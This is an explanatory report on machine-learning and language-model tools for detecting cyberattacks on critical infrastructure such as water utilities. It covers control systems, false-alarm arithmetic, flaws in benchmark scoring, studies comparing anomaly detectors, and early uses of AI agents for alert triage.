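# AI for Predictive Threat Analysis in Critical Infrastructure: What Can Be Automated and What Needs Human Judgement

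## What infrastructure operators monitor, and how automated warnings are scored

Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure would disrupt essential services, such as electricity, water, transport and health care. The companies and public bodies that run these systems monitor them for cyberattacks, and have long used software to do part of this work. "Predictive threat analysis" loosely refers to the more ambitious uses of such software: raising an alarm before an intruder does damage, estimating which software flaws attackers will exploit, and forecasting attacks that have not begun. Many of these tools use machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from past data. Some newer ones use large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots.

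In *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI*, a Georgetown University workshop report, Crichton, Ji and colleagues (2024) trace the scanning of security logs for anomalies back to the 1990s. Adoption since then has been uneven. In the documents they reviewed, they found no explicit example of generative AI in the systems that run physical equipment, and no current example of any AI in the water sector's office networks or control systems. Their documents on the water sector were dated and lacked detail, so actual use may have been wider.

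### Office computers and plant computers

Infrastructure operators run two kinds of computer system. Information technology (IT) handles data such as email, billing and staff records. Operational technology (OT) monitors or controls physical equipment. The basic unit of OT is the control loop, which the US standards agency NIST describes in its 2023 *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security*. A sensor measures a physical quantity, such as the water level in a tank, and sends the value to a controller. The controller compares it with a set point, the value the engineers want, and sends a command to an actuator such as a pump, valve or breaker. In many plants the controller is a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged industrial computer. Loops repeat at intervals of milliseconds to minutes.

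A supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system connects widely separated sites, such as pumping stations, to a control centre. Its server polls each site at a fixed interval (NIST gives 5 and 60 seconds as examples), shows the readings on the operators' screens and can send new set points back. A database called a historian stores the readings. Some hazardous processes also have a separate safety system, which brings the equipment to a safe state once a measurement crosses a preset limit. OT therefore already uses automatic action, but whether a statistical judgement about an attacker should trigger it is a newer question.

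Engineers commonly sort this equipment into layers using the Purdue model, which runs from field devices at Level 0 to business networks at Levels 4 and 5. The table pairs these levels with the AI uses listed in 2025 guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC, the US and Australian government cybersecurity agencies. The water-utility examples are illustrative.

| Purdue level | At a water utility | AI uses listed by CISA and ASD's ACSC |
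|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Tank-level gauge, pump motor, valve | Source of training data; identifying significant deviations |
| 1: local controllers | PLC at a pumping station | Small pre-trained models for local anomaly detection, load balancing and keeping a known safe state |
| 2: local supervision | SCADA server, operators' screens | Early signs of equipment anomalies, with alerts to operators |
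| 3: site-wide supervision | Historian | Predicting maintenance needs; recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Billing, email, planning | Language models and agents for workflow; threat detection on combined IT and OT data |

Much of the threat detection in this table is at the top, while the physical effects of an attack appear at the bottom, and operators put barriers in between. NIST recommends firewall rules that allow connections only between adjacent levels, so that a machine on the business network cannot connect directly to a controller. Some operators install gateways that pass data in only one direction. These barriers hinder intruders, but they also make it harder to collect all the data in one place.

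### What makes OT hard to monitor

The most obvious difference between IT and OT components is how long they stay in use. NIST puts their working life at three to five years for IT and 10 to 15 years, sometimes longer, for OT. An old controller may have no spare memory for security software and may lack error logging or password protection. Vendors sometimes withdraw support if a customer installs another company's product without their approval.

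OT systems are also harder to take offline than an office server. A treatment plant runs continuously, so its owner must often schedule an outage days or weeks ahead, after both the vendor and the operator have tested the change. Known flaws can therefore stay open until the next maintenance window, and some are never fixed because the maker no longer issues updates. IT security mainly protects the confidentiality and integrity of data, whereas OT puts human safety first and the physical process second. NIST states that "any security measure that impairs safety is unacceptable."

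Data are also difficult to centralise. CISA and ASD's ACSC list segregated networks, proprietary protocols and formats, and the large number of suppliers among the obstacles. They also warn that a central store of operational data would help an attacker plan a more targeted engineering impact. A detector's developer may therefore have only the data that one plant can supply.

OT traffic is repetitive, which helps the defender. The same server polls the same controllers for the same data at the same interval. This regularity suits an anomaly detector, a program that learns normal behaviour and raises an alarm when data depart from it. The operator has to know what normal traffic looks like before the detector can work, and NIST suggests a period of passive listening as a possible first step.

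### From a failed poll to a decision

Attacks on US water utilities in the summer of 2026 show what an automated warning system would need to catch. Intruders reached programmable logic controllers (PLCs) over the public internet, changed the passwords to lock operators out, and changed the devices' network addresses, which cut them off from the network. MeriTalk's *CISA Urges Water Utilities to Disconnect Exposed Systems* reports that CISA's 30 July alert linked the attacks to boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation. Mondaq's *Rising Cyberattacks On U.S. Water Infrastructure* (2026) says the FBI described loss of pressure and flooding. TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026* (2026) reports that CISA counted more than 100 internet-exposed water systems among that month's targets. The attacks seem to have required little skill. Bill Wright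 of the technology company Everpure told MeriTalk that exposed controllers and default passwords may have been enough. Taking controllers off the public internet protects against such attacks better than any detector does.

Suppose a similar attack hits a fictional town utility with good monitoring. At 02:10 someone logs in to the PLC at a pumping station through a cellular modem that a contractor installed years ago, then changes the password and network address. A minute later the SCADA server polls the station and gets no response.

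Before any analysis, operators have to decide which signals to record and where to send them. The server already logs its failed polls, but the utility will have a record of the login only if someone knew about the modem and arranged to monitor it. CISA warned in July that attackers were reaching utilities through modems that may not be listed in any inventory. Process data can also be misleading. Mondaq describes related attacks in which intruders changed what operators saw on their screens and disabled alarm and shutdown logic, so conditions became unsafe without staff being alerted.

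At the detection step, software decides whether the data depart far enough from normal to justify an alarm. A missed poll by itself may be due to a bad radio link, but one just after a 2 a.m. login from an unfamiliar address deserves attention. People set the alarm threshold beforehand, and a lower threshold catches more attacks but produces more false alarms.

The alarm goes to the security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks and handles incidents. At a small utility, it goes to whoever is on call. The person who receives it performs triage, which means deciding which alerts are real and which to handle first. This alarm might not be an attack, since the contractor might be doing night work or the modem might have failed, so an analyst checks the maintenance schedule and telephones the contractor.

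Ranking depends on facts that network logs don't contain, such as how many hours of water the tank holds and whether the station supplies a hospital. The utility also has to rank weaknesses. If an intruder got in through one forgotten modem, engineers must choose which other stations to inspect in the morning and which unpatched flaws can wait.

The last step is to decide which action to take and who may order it. Disconnecting the modem would help contain the intrusion, but it also cuts off the utility's own remote access. Restarting the controller might stop the pumps. In SC Media's *Unspecified threat actors targeting US water systems, CISA warns*, David Sequino of the security company OmniTrust says that mid-stream reboots risk immediate disruption of service. The utility may prefer to send a crew to run the station by hand. NIST asks operators to consider how automated blocking could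 affect OT before they deploy it, and says that some may place such tools nearer the business network. Operators may also need to act quickly. Harry Thomas of the security company Frenos told SC Media that defenders in Minnesota, where more than 30 water systems came under attack in two days, may have had a matter of hours to respond.

### Three meanings of "predictive"

Vendors and researchers apply the word "predictive" to different parts of this chain, and the differences affect what counts as success.

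In its most modest sense, prediction means detecting an attack that is already under way before it does damage. Husák, Komárková and colleagues (2019) would hardly call this prediction, since they describe intrusion detection as mostly reactive in *Survey of Attack Projection, Prediction, and Forecasting in Cyber Security*. It may still be the most valuable kind for an operator, because an alarm at 02:11 leaves nearly six hours to act if a tank would otherwise run dry at 08:00.

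Predictive analysis can also mean estimating which software flaws attackers will exploit. These estimates concern flaws in products, often ones that many organisations use, and can be made even if the operator has not been attacked. For example, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that a flaw will be exploited somewhere within 30 days.

In its most ambitious sense, predictive threat analysis means forecasting future attacks. Husák and colleagues distinguish several such tasks. Attack projection predicts an intruder's next move in an attack already under way. Intrusion prediction forecasts what type of attack will occur, when and where, with no earlier activity to work from. Situation forecasting estimates whether attacks on a whole network will rise or fall.

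Alarms are easier to check than estimates of exploitation, and forecasts are the hardest to check. An analyst can usually examine an alarm within hours. A 30-day estimate can be checked only after the 30 days have passed, and only with some way of learning about exploitation elsewhere. A forecast of an intruder's next move may never be tested fairly, because a defender who acts on it can prevent that move.

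### The measures

A hypothetical detector divides the year into 525,600 one-minute windows and, for each one, either raises an alarm or does not. Ten windows contain an attack, so the base rate, the share of examined cases that are real attacks, is 10 in 525,600, or about 0.0019%.

Recall is the share of real cases that the system catches. If the detector raises an alarm in nine of the ten attack windows, its recall is 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that trigger an alarm, assumed here to be 0.1%, or one harmless minute in a thousand. Precision is the share of alarms that are real. Recall and the false-positive rate are calculated from cases already known to be real or harmless, but the analyst on duty sees only an alarm and needs precision to judge how likely it is to be real.

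Accuracy, the share of windows the detector classifies correctly, is close to useless here because a detector that never raised an alarm would score 99.998%.

Some tools give a probability instead of a yes or no. Such a tool is well calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about one in five of the alerts it rates at 20% proves real. A tool can rank alerts correctly and still be badly calibrated, since halving every probability leaves the order unchanged. Poor calibration does no harm to an analyst who works down from the top of the list, but it matters a great deal if the operator has a rule such as "isolate the machine above 90%".

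The false-alarm budget is the rate of false alarms that staff have time to investigate, set in advance from the staff rota. An operator can then check what recall a detector achieves within that budget, which is more informative than a recall figure alone.

### Why a good detector produces mostly false alarms

Precision follows from the other quantities. Call the base rate *b*, the recall *r* and the false-positive rate *f*. Out of *N* windows, *b* × *N* contain an attack, and the detector raises a true alarm in *r* × *b* × *N* of them. The remaining (1 − *b*) × *N* are harmless, and *f* × (1 − *b*) × *N* of those produce false alarms. Dividing true alarms by all alarms cancels *N*:

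precision = (*b* × *r*) / (*b* × *r* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for converting the probability of an alarm given an attack into the probability of an attack given an alarm. The invented detector raises false alarms on 0.1% of 525,590 harmless windows, or about 526 a year, along with nine true alarms. Its precision is therefore 9 in 535, or about 1.7%.

Most people guess far higher, because they attend to the 90% and the 0.1% and forget how rare attacks are. Psychologists call this the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (1999) applied the argument to intrusion detection in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, and extended it the following year in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. He imagined a small office network that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions,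 each touching ten records. The base rate is therefore 2 in 100,000, very close to the one above. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, only around 2% would be real. Reducing recall from 100% to 70% has much less effect, lowering precision only from 66% to 58% at the stricter false-positive rate. Axelsson concluded that a detector's ability to suppress false alarms is what limits its usefulness.

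He then compared this standard with published test results. The anomaly detectors had false-positive rates at least ten times too high. Some detectors that looked for known attack patterns came close to the target, though he doubted that their results would hold on real networks. Those tests are more than 25 years old and are weak evidence about current products, but the arithmetic behind the standard still applies.

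Axelsson had weaker evidence for his view of how staff respond to false alarms. He believed they would soon learn to ignore a system whose alarms were false half the time, but he knew of no experiments on this in intrusion detection and relied on studies of operators in settings such as power stations and paper mills.

An alarm with a precision of 1.7% is still useful. When it sounds, the estimated chance of an attack in that minute rises from 1 in 52,560 to about 1 in 59, a nearly 900-fold increase. That is enough to justify a quick check, but weak grounds for shutting down a pump. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, a later paper on the same problem, proposes waiting-time policies for deciding when to respond, because acting on every signal is expensive and ignoring the signals makes the detector useless.

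### Fifty detectors

One such detector raises about ten false alarms a week, which is manageable. A utility with 50 sites might run 50 of them, which would raise about 26,280 false alarms a year, or 72 a day. If each takes 20 minutes to investigate, that adds up to 24 hours of staff time a day.

Precision depends on how the attacks are spread across the sites. If every site suffers ten attack windows a year, the true alarms also multiply by 50, to 450, and precision stays at 1.7%. An attacker is more likely to target only one site. In that case, nine of the year's roughly 26,300 alarms are true, or about one in 2,900.

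The same calculation can be run in reverse, starting from the number of false alarms staff can handle and working back to the false-positive rate required. Suppose they can handle one a week across all 50 sites. Each detector must then keep its false-positive rate near 2 in a million, about 500 times lower than the rate assumed here. Few developers could demonstrate such a low rate, because a single site would produce only about one false alarm in a year of harmless data.

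An easier remedy is to test each alarm a second time. Real attacks make up 1.7% of the single detector's 535 alarms, a much higher base rate than the first test faced. If the second test keeps 90% of the real attacks and wrongly passes 1% of the false alarms, about eight true alarms and five false ones remain, and precision rises to about 60%. Triage improves precision in this way, but only if the two tests err for different reasons. A second program that reads the same network data may well mistake the same maintenance job for an attack, whereas a telephone call to the contractor provides information that the detector never had.

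These calculations also treat each minute as a separate case, but a real event can span many minutes. An attack that lasts ten minutes fills ten windows, and one alarm among them may be enough to alert operators. A maintenance job can set off 30 alarms in a row that operators can explain with a single call. Axelsson acknowledged the problem of choosing a unit and counted ten log records as one event. Anyone comparing two detectors needs to know whether their published figures count minutes, alarms or whole attacks, because the same detector can look excellent on one count and poor on another.

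## Detecting attacks in process measurements and control networks

An anomaly detector for a plant starts from a record of normal operation. Engineers export several weeks of readings from the historian, such as tank level, pump speed, flow and pressure every 30 seconds, and remove any periods they know to be abnormal. They then fit a model to the rest. Once the detector is running, the model calculates an expected value for every new reading. The difference between the actual and expected values is the residual, and a scoring rule combines the residuals of all the sensors into one anomaly score. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Detection Fail?*, write the steps in roughly this form:

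residual: *r*ₜ = *y*ₜ − *ŷ*ₜ

alarm if *s*ₜ > *τ*

Here *y*ₜ is the reading at time *t*, *ŷ*ₜ the expected value, *s*ₜ the score and *τ* the threshold. Engineers can set *τ* without any examples of attacks, for instance at the 99th percentile of the scores in the record of normal operation. One normal reading in a hundred will then trigger an alarm, provided the plant keeps behaving as it did in that record.

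### The models

Process engineers had adopted principal component analysis (PCA) for this work by the early 1990s, as Blakely (2026) recounts in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*. PCA finds the few directions in which normal readings vary most. Let *x* be the list of current readings, each rescaled so that its normal average is 0 and its normal standard deviation is 1, and let *P* be the matrix whose columns are those directions. *PPᵀx* is then the closest match to *x* that the normal patterns can produce. The anomaly score is the squared distance between them, or squared prediction error:

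SPE = ‖*x* − *PPᵀx*‖²

Suppose that flow and pressure at a pumping station normally rise and fall together, so the single direction (1, 1)/√2 describes them. If both are two standard deviations above average, *x* is (2, 2), the reconstruction is also (2, 2), and the SPE is 0. If flow is one standard deviation above average and pressure is one below, *x* is (1, −1), the reconstruction is (0, 0), and the SPE is 1² + 1² = 2. Neither value is unusual on its own, but the combination breaks the usual pattern and might mean a burst pipe or a falsified sensor reading. A reading of (6, 6) would also have an SPE of 0 despite being far from average, so engineers often add Hotelling's T², which measures how far a reading is from average along the directions of usual variation.

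An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses the readings into fewer numbers and then rebuilds them. Its residual means the same as in PCA, but the network can model curved relationships, such as the one between a pump's speed and its power draw. Long short-term memory (LSTM) networks can forecast the next reading from earlier ones, which helps detect a tank that is filling too slowly while every individual level looks normal. Graph models such as GDN learn which sensors help to predict one another and use those relationships to forecast each sensor's readings. Transformer models such as TranAD reconstruct a stretch of readings, giving more weight to the moments most relevant to each reading.

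### Process data, network traffic and signatures

The same methods can work on network traffic, using data on which machines communicate, the intervals between their messages and the commands they send. Abshari and Sridhar (2025) write in *Cyber-Physical Systems Security* that most research on anomalies in physical systems concentrates on sensors, actuators and mechanical parts, and argue that this focus misses how physical and cyber anomalies interact.

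The water attacks of summer 2026 show why an operator may want both process and network detectors. When an intruder logs in to a controller and changes its password, the tank level stays the same, so a process detector cannot detect the change. A network detector could raise an alarm at the login. But if an intruder takes over the engineers' workstation and sends properly formed commands at a normal hour, the traffic may look routine, and the evidence appears only when the pumps behave oddly.

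Unlike both, signature rules compare data with a list of known attack patterns. The analyst can see from a match what the software has found, and false alarms can be rare if the pattern is specific. However, the rules can miss attacks that nobody has catalogued. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, describe anomaly detection as a complement to such rules, because normal behaviour is often easier to record than a comprehensive set of attacks.

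An anomaly alarm carries less information than a signature match because it shows only that readings are unusual. A worn valve can produce the same residual as an intruder. According to Abshari and Sridhar, separating attacks from faults in real time is often impractical.

### How published scores mislead

Much of the evidence on process detectors comes from three testbeds: SWaT, a small water treatment plant; WADI, a water distribution network; and HAI, which combines real control hardware with simulation. Because their operators built them for research and attacked them on purpose, attacks make up an unrealistically large share of the data. In the versions that Shi and colleagues used, the share is about 12% of readings in SWaT, 6% to 7% in WADI and 2% to 4% in HAI. Precision falls as attacks become rarer, so a detector would have far lower precision at a utility that suffers ten minutes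 of attack a year than it had on SWaT.

Papers usually report the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Many evaluations first apply a rule called point adjustment. If a detector flags at least one reading in a continuous attack, the rule counts every reading in that attack as detected. Suppose a detector flags 20 of 1,000 readings at random, and 100 of the 1,000 belong to a single attack. If two of the flagged readings fall inside the attack, the rule counts all 100 attack readings as detected.

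| Scoring | True alarms | False alarms | Missed readings | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading by reading | 2 | 18 | 98 | 10% | 2% | 0.03 |
| After point adjustment | 100 | 18 | 0 | 85% | 100% | 0.92 |

The adjustment rule has a sensible motive because, as *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022) explains, one alert during an attack may be enough for a timely reaction. But if an attack spans 100 readings, a single lucky hit counts as 100 correct readings, while each false alarm still counts only once. According to *Self-Supervised Time-Series Anomaly Detection Using Learnable Data Augmentation* (2024), Kim and colleagues showed in 2022 that random scores beat the leading methods on most benchmark datasets after adjustment but had the worst F1 without it.

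Researchers have proposed several fixes. If one warning per attack is enough, *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) recommends a composite score that combines the share of attacks caught with precision measured over individual readings. The random detector above would score 0.18. Another rule, PA%K, gives the credit only if the detector flags at least K% of the attack, and *Detecting the Undetectable* (2026) summarises the result over every K from 0 to 100.

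Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, tested whether random scores could still do well under the newer measures of detector performance. In a single run, they could not. Lyu then kept the best of several random runs, and counted a measure as failing when random scores came close to the best real detector on a quarter of the data series. Affiliation-F1 failed after three runs, and measures based on the ROC curve failed after nine to eleven. PA%K and measures based on precision and recall rarely failed.

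A common measure, the area under the ROC curve (AUC), is the probability that a randomly chosen attack reading scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. AUC needs no threshold, which is convenient for researchers, but an operator cannot run a detector without one. Some papers report results at the threshold that performs best on the test data, but finding it requires labels that a working plant would not have.

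Shi and colleagues tested thresholds set from normal data instead. On HAI, they applied two scoring rules to the same residuals and set each threshold to flag 0.5% of normal readings. The rule with the better AUC (0.890 against 0.842) flagged 2.19% of normal readings in the test, more than four times the intended rate. The other rule flagged 0.51% but caught only 38% of attack readings, compared with 72% for the first.

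### Eleven detectors on a simulator and a real plant

In an October 2026 preprint, Blakely, a researcher at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, set the false-positive rate before seeing any results. The detectors make a decision every 30 seconds, or 2,880 times a day, so a rate of 0.1% produces about three false alarms a day. Blakely chose 0.1% as the main rate because a control room could plausibly have the staff to handle that many alarms.

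The tests used two processes. One is the Tennessee Eastman process, a public simulation of a chemical plant with 53 data channels. The other is a real test facility with 143 channels that circulates hot liquid sodium. The 11 detectors belong to four families:

- Classical: PCA reconstruction, Hotelling's T², isolation forest (which scores how easily random splits separate a reading from the rest) and change-point detection.
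- Neural: an autoencoder and an LSTM forecaster.
- Dependency: a Bayesian network and a program that checks whether the usual correlations between channels still hold.
- Causal: three methods that try to learn which channels drive which.

Blakely trained each detector on normal recordings from its own process, then altered copies of those recordings to imitate attacks. Each of the nine kinds of disturbance came from a control flaw identified in a hazard analysis of the facility. Two could not run on the simulator because it lacks the necessary equipment.

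Each disturbance has four severity tiers. In tier 1, the altered values stay within the channel's normal operating range. Tier 2 spreads them well outside that range but within the channel's permitted limits, tier 3 pushes them towards those limits, and tier 4 extends their range beyond the limits. The tiers are defined relative to each channel, so the same disturbance can run on very different plants.

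Blakely reports mainly tier 2 results because nothing at that tier trips a plant's ordinary limit alarms. The study's limit alarm raised no false alarms, but its median detection rate was zero through tier 3 and only 11% at tier 4.

The results section gives the best detector in each family at tier 2 and the 0.1% budget. Each cell in the table below shows the share of altered readings flagged on the real plant, then on the simulator. The table omits replays of earlier readings, where every family's rate was zero on both processes.

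| Disturbance | Classical | Neural | Dependency | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several temperature sensors moved together | 1.00 / – | 0.12 / – | 0.02 / – | 1.00 / – |
| Artificial oscillation in flow | 0.06 / 1.00 | 0.01 / 0.34 | 0.00 / 0.84 | 0.04 / 1.00 |
| Small changes that imitate an operator | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.12 / 0.01 | 0.02 / 0.01 | 0.65 / 1.00 |
| Control loop driven towards instability | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.01 / 0.90 | 0.02 / 0.95 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
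| Linked channels moved consistently | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.02 / 0.41 | 0.02 / 1.00 | 0.09 / 0.83 |
| Sensor pinned at an abnormal value | 1.00 / – | 0.10 / – | 0.02 / – | 0.00 / – |
| Growing noise and loss of precision | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.00 / 0.79 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.07 / 1.00 |
| Slow sensor drift with dropouts | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.10 / 1.00 | 0.02 / 1.00 | 0.17 / 1.00 |

The drop in detection from simulator to plant varies widely. The best classical detector still flagged every altered reading in seven of the nine plant disturbances, and of the seven disturbances run on both processes, it did worse on the plant in only one, flow oscillation. The neural family never exceeded 12% on the plant, although it had reached about 90% or more on two simulated disturbances. Six of the neural and causal figures are also unstable, moving by more than 0.06 when Blakely left out one of five repeat runs.

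No single product would give an operator all the results in the classical column, because each figure comes from whichever classical detector did best on that disturbance. The classical family also had the most detectors to choose from. Change-point detection, for instance, which scores how fast readings change, could not distinguish a constant offset from normal data and rated a frozen sensor as less suspicious than a healthy one. PCA reconstruction detected the frozen sensor perfectly. Running several classical detectors together would cover more of these gaps, but four detectors with three false alarms a day each could produce up to 12 false alarms a day.

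A detector with a low detection rate can still raise several alarms during an attack, because the rate is measured per reading. An hour of flow oscillation contains 120 readings, so a rate of 0.06 would produce about seven alarms. However, even an hour of replay would produce almost none.

### Why the ranking carried over better than the rates

Blakely also ranked the detectors from best to worst on each process, using all four tiers. At the 0.1% budget, Kendall's rank correlation between the two rankings was 0.54 (1 means identical and 0 means unrelated), and about 22% of detector pairs were ranked in opposite order.

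Detectors can keep the same ranking even when all their detection rates fall sharply. If three detectors catch 90%, 60% and 30% of altered readings on a simulator and 30%, 10% and 2% in the plant, their order is unchanged, but planning staffing or safety margins around the 90% would be a serious mistake. The order probably depends partly on what each detector measures. A detector that responds only to change will miss a constant offset in any plant. Its detection rate on other disturbances also depends on how noisy the plant is and how close the detector's normal scores come to the threshold, both of which vary by site. This explanation of the results is plausible, but Blakely did not test it, and the paper does not identify what lowered the rates in the real plant.

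In the paper, the ranking of detectors changed more from one disturbance to another within a single process (median correlations of 0.42 and 0.48) than between the two processes for the same disturbance (0.60). The type of attack therefore seems to matter more than the plant when choosing a detector. The evidence that rankings carry over between processes is still thin. A correlation as large as the one observed would arise by chance about one time in 41 with the tiers pooled, but about one time in six at tier 2 alone. Blakely claims a positive association but not statistical significance.

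### Thirty methods on real distillation data

Four months earlier, *Beyond Tennessee Eastman* (Hartung, Muraleedharan et al., 2026) compared 30 methods, 26 of them based on deep learning, on the same simulator and on a small distillation plant in Germany. The plant data cover three chemical systems and come from *NoBOOM*, a public collection that also includes data from a running process at the chemical company BASF. Average F1 fell from 0.859 on the simulator to 0.532 on the plant, and no method averaged above 0.718 on any of the three systems.

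Hartung and colleagues attribute the gap to differences between simulated and real faults. A simulated fault usually begins as a sudden step and persists, whereas real faults, such as a slow blockage, develop gradually. Control loops also hide faults. If a blockage reduces flow, the controller opens a valve to compensate, so the flow reading stays near its set point and the fault shows up in the valve position instead. Sensor noise was 5 to 20 times higher in the real plant than in the simulator. The simulator may also be too easy a test to be informative, since the paper cites earlier work in which an untrained neural network scored above 0.93.

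Even the F1 score of 0.532 may overstate performance. Faults made up 25% to 41% of the test readings, so a program that flagged every reading would score between 0.40 and 0.58 under the ordinary F1. This comparison is only approximate because Hartung and colleagues used a version of F1 based on overlapping intervals.

The two studies disagree about which family of methods works better. Deep learning did better on the distillation data, while classical methods did clearly better on the sodium facility. Averaged across the three chemical systems, the top deep-learning score was 0.624 and the top classical score was 0.562, although no single deep-learning method led on all three. Differences in how the studies were run could explain the disagreement. Hartung and colleagues gave every method up to 24 hours and selected its best settings, whereas Blakely used one configuration throughout and never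 tuned the neural networks. F1 also does not measure performance at three false alarms a day. An operator should not conclude from either paper that one family is better in general.

Both studies cover steady operation almost exclusively. Hartung and colleagues removed start-up and shutdown data, and 96% of the labelled segments in Blakely's plant record were steady. Blakely expects neural methods to overtake classical ones in plants that often change state, but had no data to test this. The distillation study also contains faults, some deliberately induced, but no attacks, and its pilot plant is too small to represent industry as a whole.

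Blakely's attacks are synthetic edits to old recordings, so the controllers never responded to them. The detectors had trained on the same period they were tested on, and their thresholds also came from training data. The simulator and the real facility are also different processes, so the design cannot show that simulation itself caused the difference.

### When the plant changes

A detection threshold set on last year's data may be unreliable if the plant's behavior has changed since then. Shi and colleagues tested this with five detectors on the SWaT, WADI and HAI datasets. They set each threshold at the 99th percentile of the normal training record, which should flag 1% of normal readings. On SWaT, four of the five detectors flagged about 80%. The fifth, GeCo, which derives explicit process models from normal data, flagged 1.3%. The study did not establish what had changed physically.

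They then tried two remedies. A moving threshold uses the 99th percentile of the scores in a recent 12-hour window. A guarded update goes further by recalculating every hour what normal residuals look like. It pauses if more than 20% of the previous hour was in alarm, so it doesn't learn from an attack. The table gives the share of attack readings caught on SWaT, then the share of normal readings flagged.

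| Detector | Original threshold | Moving threshold | Guarded update |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDN | 93% / 80% | 16% / 10% | 35% / 1.3% |
| FuSAGNet | 95% / 79% | 20% / 2.0% | 71% / 1.4% |
| TranAD | 93% / 78% | 1.0% / 2.2% | 7.1% / 2.1% |
| NSIBF | 94% / 80% | 71% / 3.3% | 40% / 4.7% |
| GeCo | 69% / 1.3% | 16% / 0.7% | 5.2% / 1.2% |

The guarded update improved FuSAGNet's performance from useless to respectable but ruined that of GeCo, which already worked well. One cause is an attack in SWaT that lasts about ten hours. A detector that keeps learning from recent data can come to treat such a long attack as normal, and the guard does not always prevent this.

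Shi and colleagues found that updating detectors selectively worked better than updating all of them or none. They screened 15 combinations of detector and testbed for persistently high scores, without using attack labels, and updated the seven that the screen selected. The mean AUC was 0.809, compared with 0.759 when all were updated and 0.751 when none were. The screen used the whole recording, which a live system cannot do. It also transferred poorly to short chemical batches, where updates helped in only five of the 17 recordings it selected.

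### Contaminated training data

Besides relearning, an attack can enter the normal record when an engineer exports a historian file that includes an undetected intrusion, or when an intruder alters the stored data. In August 2026, Ozbek and colleagues used SWaT to measure how such contamination affects 11 detectors. They added attack readings labelled as normal to the training data, in amounts equal to 1% to 10% of the clean training data, and kept the validation and test data clean.

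One attack reading for every hundred normal ones in the training data sharply lowered the F1 scores of some of the best methods. An LSTM autoencoder, which scored highest on clean data, fell from 0.881 to about 0.440. Three methods that judge a reading by its nearest neighbours in the training data fell from 0.848–0.876 to 0.305–0.398. Once the training data contains an attack reading, a similar attack has a close neighbour there and so looks normal.

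PCA started lower, at 0.813, but lost at most 0.045 in any test. A one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around normal data, lost at most 0.068. Isolation forest had a clean score of 0.733 and lost nothing. These methods summarise the whole record, so a few bad readings have less influence. Adding modest random noise to normal readings did little harm to any detector.

The amount of damage may differ in a working plant. For most detectors, Ozbek and colleagues split the data at random, so readings from the same attack, perhaps moments apart, could end up in both the contaminated training set and the test set. A real intruder's next attack might resemble the contamination less closely. The contamination was also not designed to defeat any particular detector. Ozbek and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Rubinstein and colleagues in which deliberate poisoning did distort PCA,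 so PCA's stability here does not show that it is safe against a skilled attacker.

The paper recommends integrity controls on training data but does not test any. The defence it does test is the choice of detector, which involves a trade-off because PCA missed 31% of attack readings in the clean results, compared with 20% for the LSTM autoencoder.

### Attackers who stay within normal ranges

An intruder who understands the plant may keep every falsified value plausible. Kreso, Tarif and colleagues (2026) argue in *Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* that large neural networks can be poorly suited to detecting this. A model flexible enough to reconstruct almost any normal reading may also reconstruct a subtle manipulation, leaving only a small residual (the difference between the actual reading and the model's output). Their alternative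 keeps a simple running model of the process and compares the last 60 residuals, as a group, with the pattern seen in normal operation. A shift too small to notice in one reading can show up in the average of 60, or when two sensors' errors begin to move together.

The paper reports F1 scores for its new method of 0.832 on SWaT and 0.615 on WADI. In the same tests, PCA scored 0.651 and 0.395, while TranAD was close behind the new method at 0.825 and 0.602. The new method had a clearer advantage in speed on one slow manipulation of a water level, where it raised an alarm after 43.5 seconds and TranAD after 88. The paper says the earlier alarm prevents physical damage, but the test measured only the delay, and for a single attack.

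The defence also missed about half of the attack readings on WADI. Its threshold allows a false-positive rate of 1%, which would mean about 29 false alarms a day at Blakely's 30-second interval. The developers tested it themselves on attacks recorded before the method existed, so none of the attackers was trying to evade it. Blakely has the same reservation about the 11 detectors, and warns that an intruder who can query a detector, or who stays just under its threshold, is a stronger threat than any in the study.

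Replay is the clearest case. The intruder sends real readings from an earlier hour, so each has the right noise and the right relationship to its neighbours. This helps to explain why all four families in Blakely's study failed on it. A better model of the same readings may not help. The operator needs evidence from a source the intruder has not replaced, such as network records of who is sending the data or a worker's reading of the gauge on the tank.

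## Language models that sort alerts and read threat reports

Gathering evidence from several sources is slow, and some security operations centres (SOCs) now use large language models for part of it. A model on its own only reads and writes text, so to investigate an alert it needs software that sends its queries to databases and returns the results. Engineers call the model and this software together an agent. The main database in a SOC is the security information and event management system (SIEM), which collects logs from across the organisation and raises an alert when they match a rule.

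At the fictional town utility described earlier, someone logged in to a pumping station's controller at 02:10 and the next poll failed. An agent receives the alert as text giving the time, the device and the rule that fired. It looks up the controller in the asset register, searches past cases for failed polls at that station, and queries the SIEM for other logins from the same address. The software adds each result to the model's input, and the model then writes either another query or a verdict with reasons. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (2026) describes a workflow of this kind, in which several coordinated models query log sources to put an alert in context.

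The same agent can do four jobs, and a mistake costs something different in each.

| Job | At the pumping station | If the output is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising | Condenses the login, password change and failed poll into two lines | The reader is misled but can still open the original logs |
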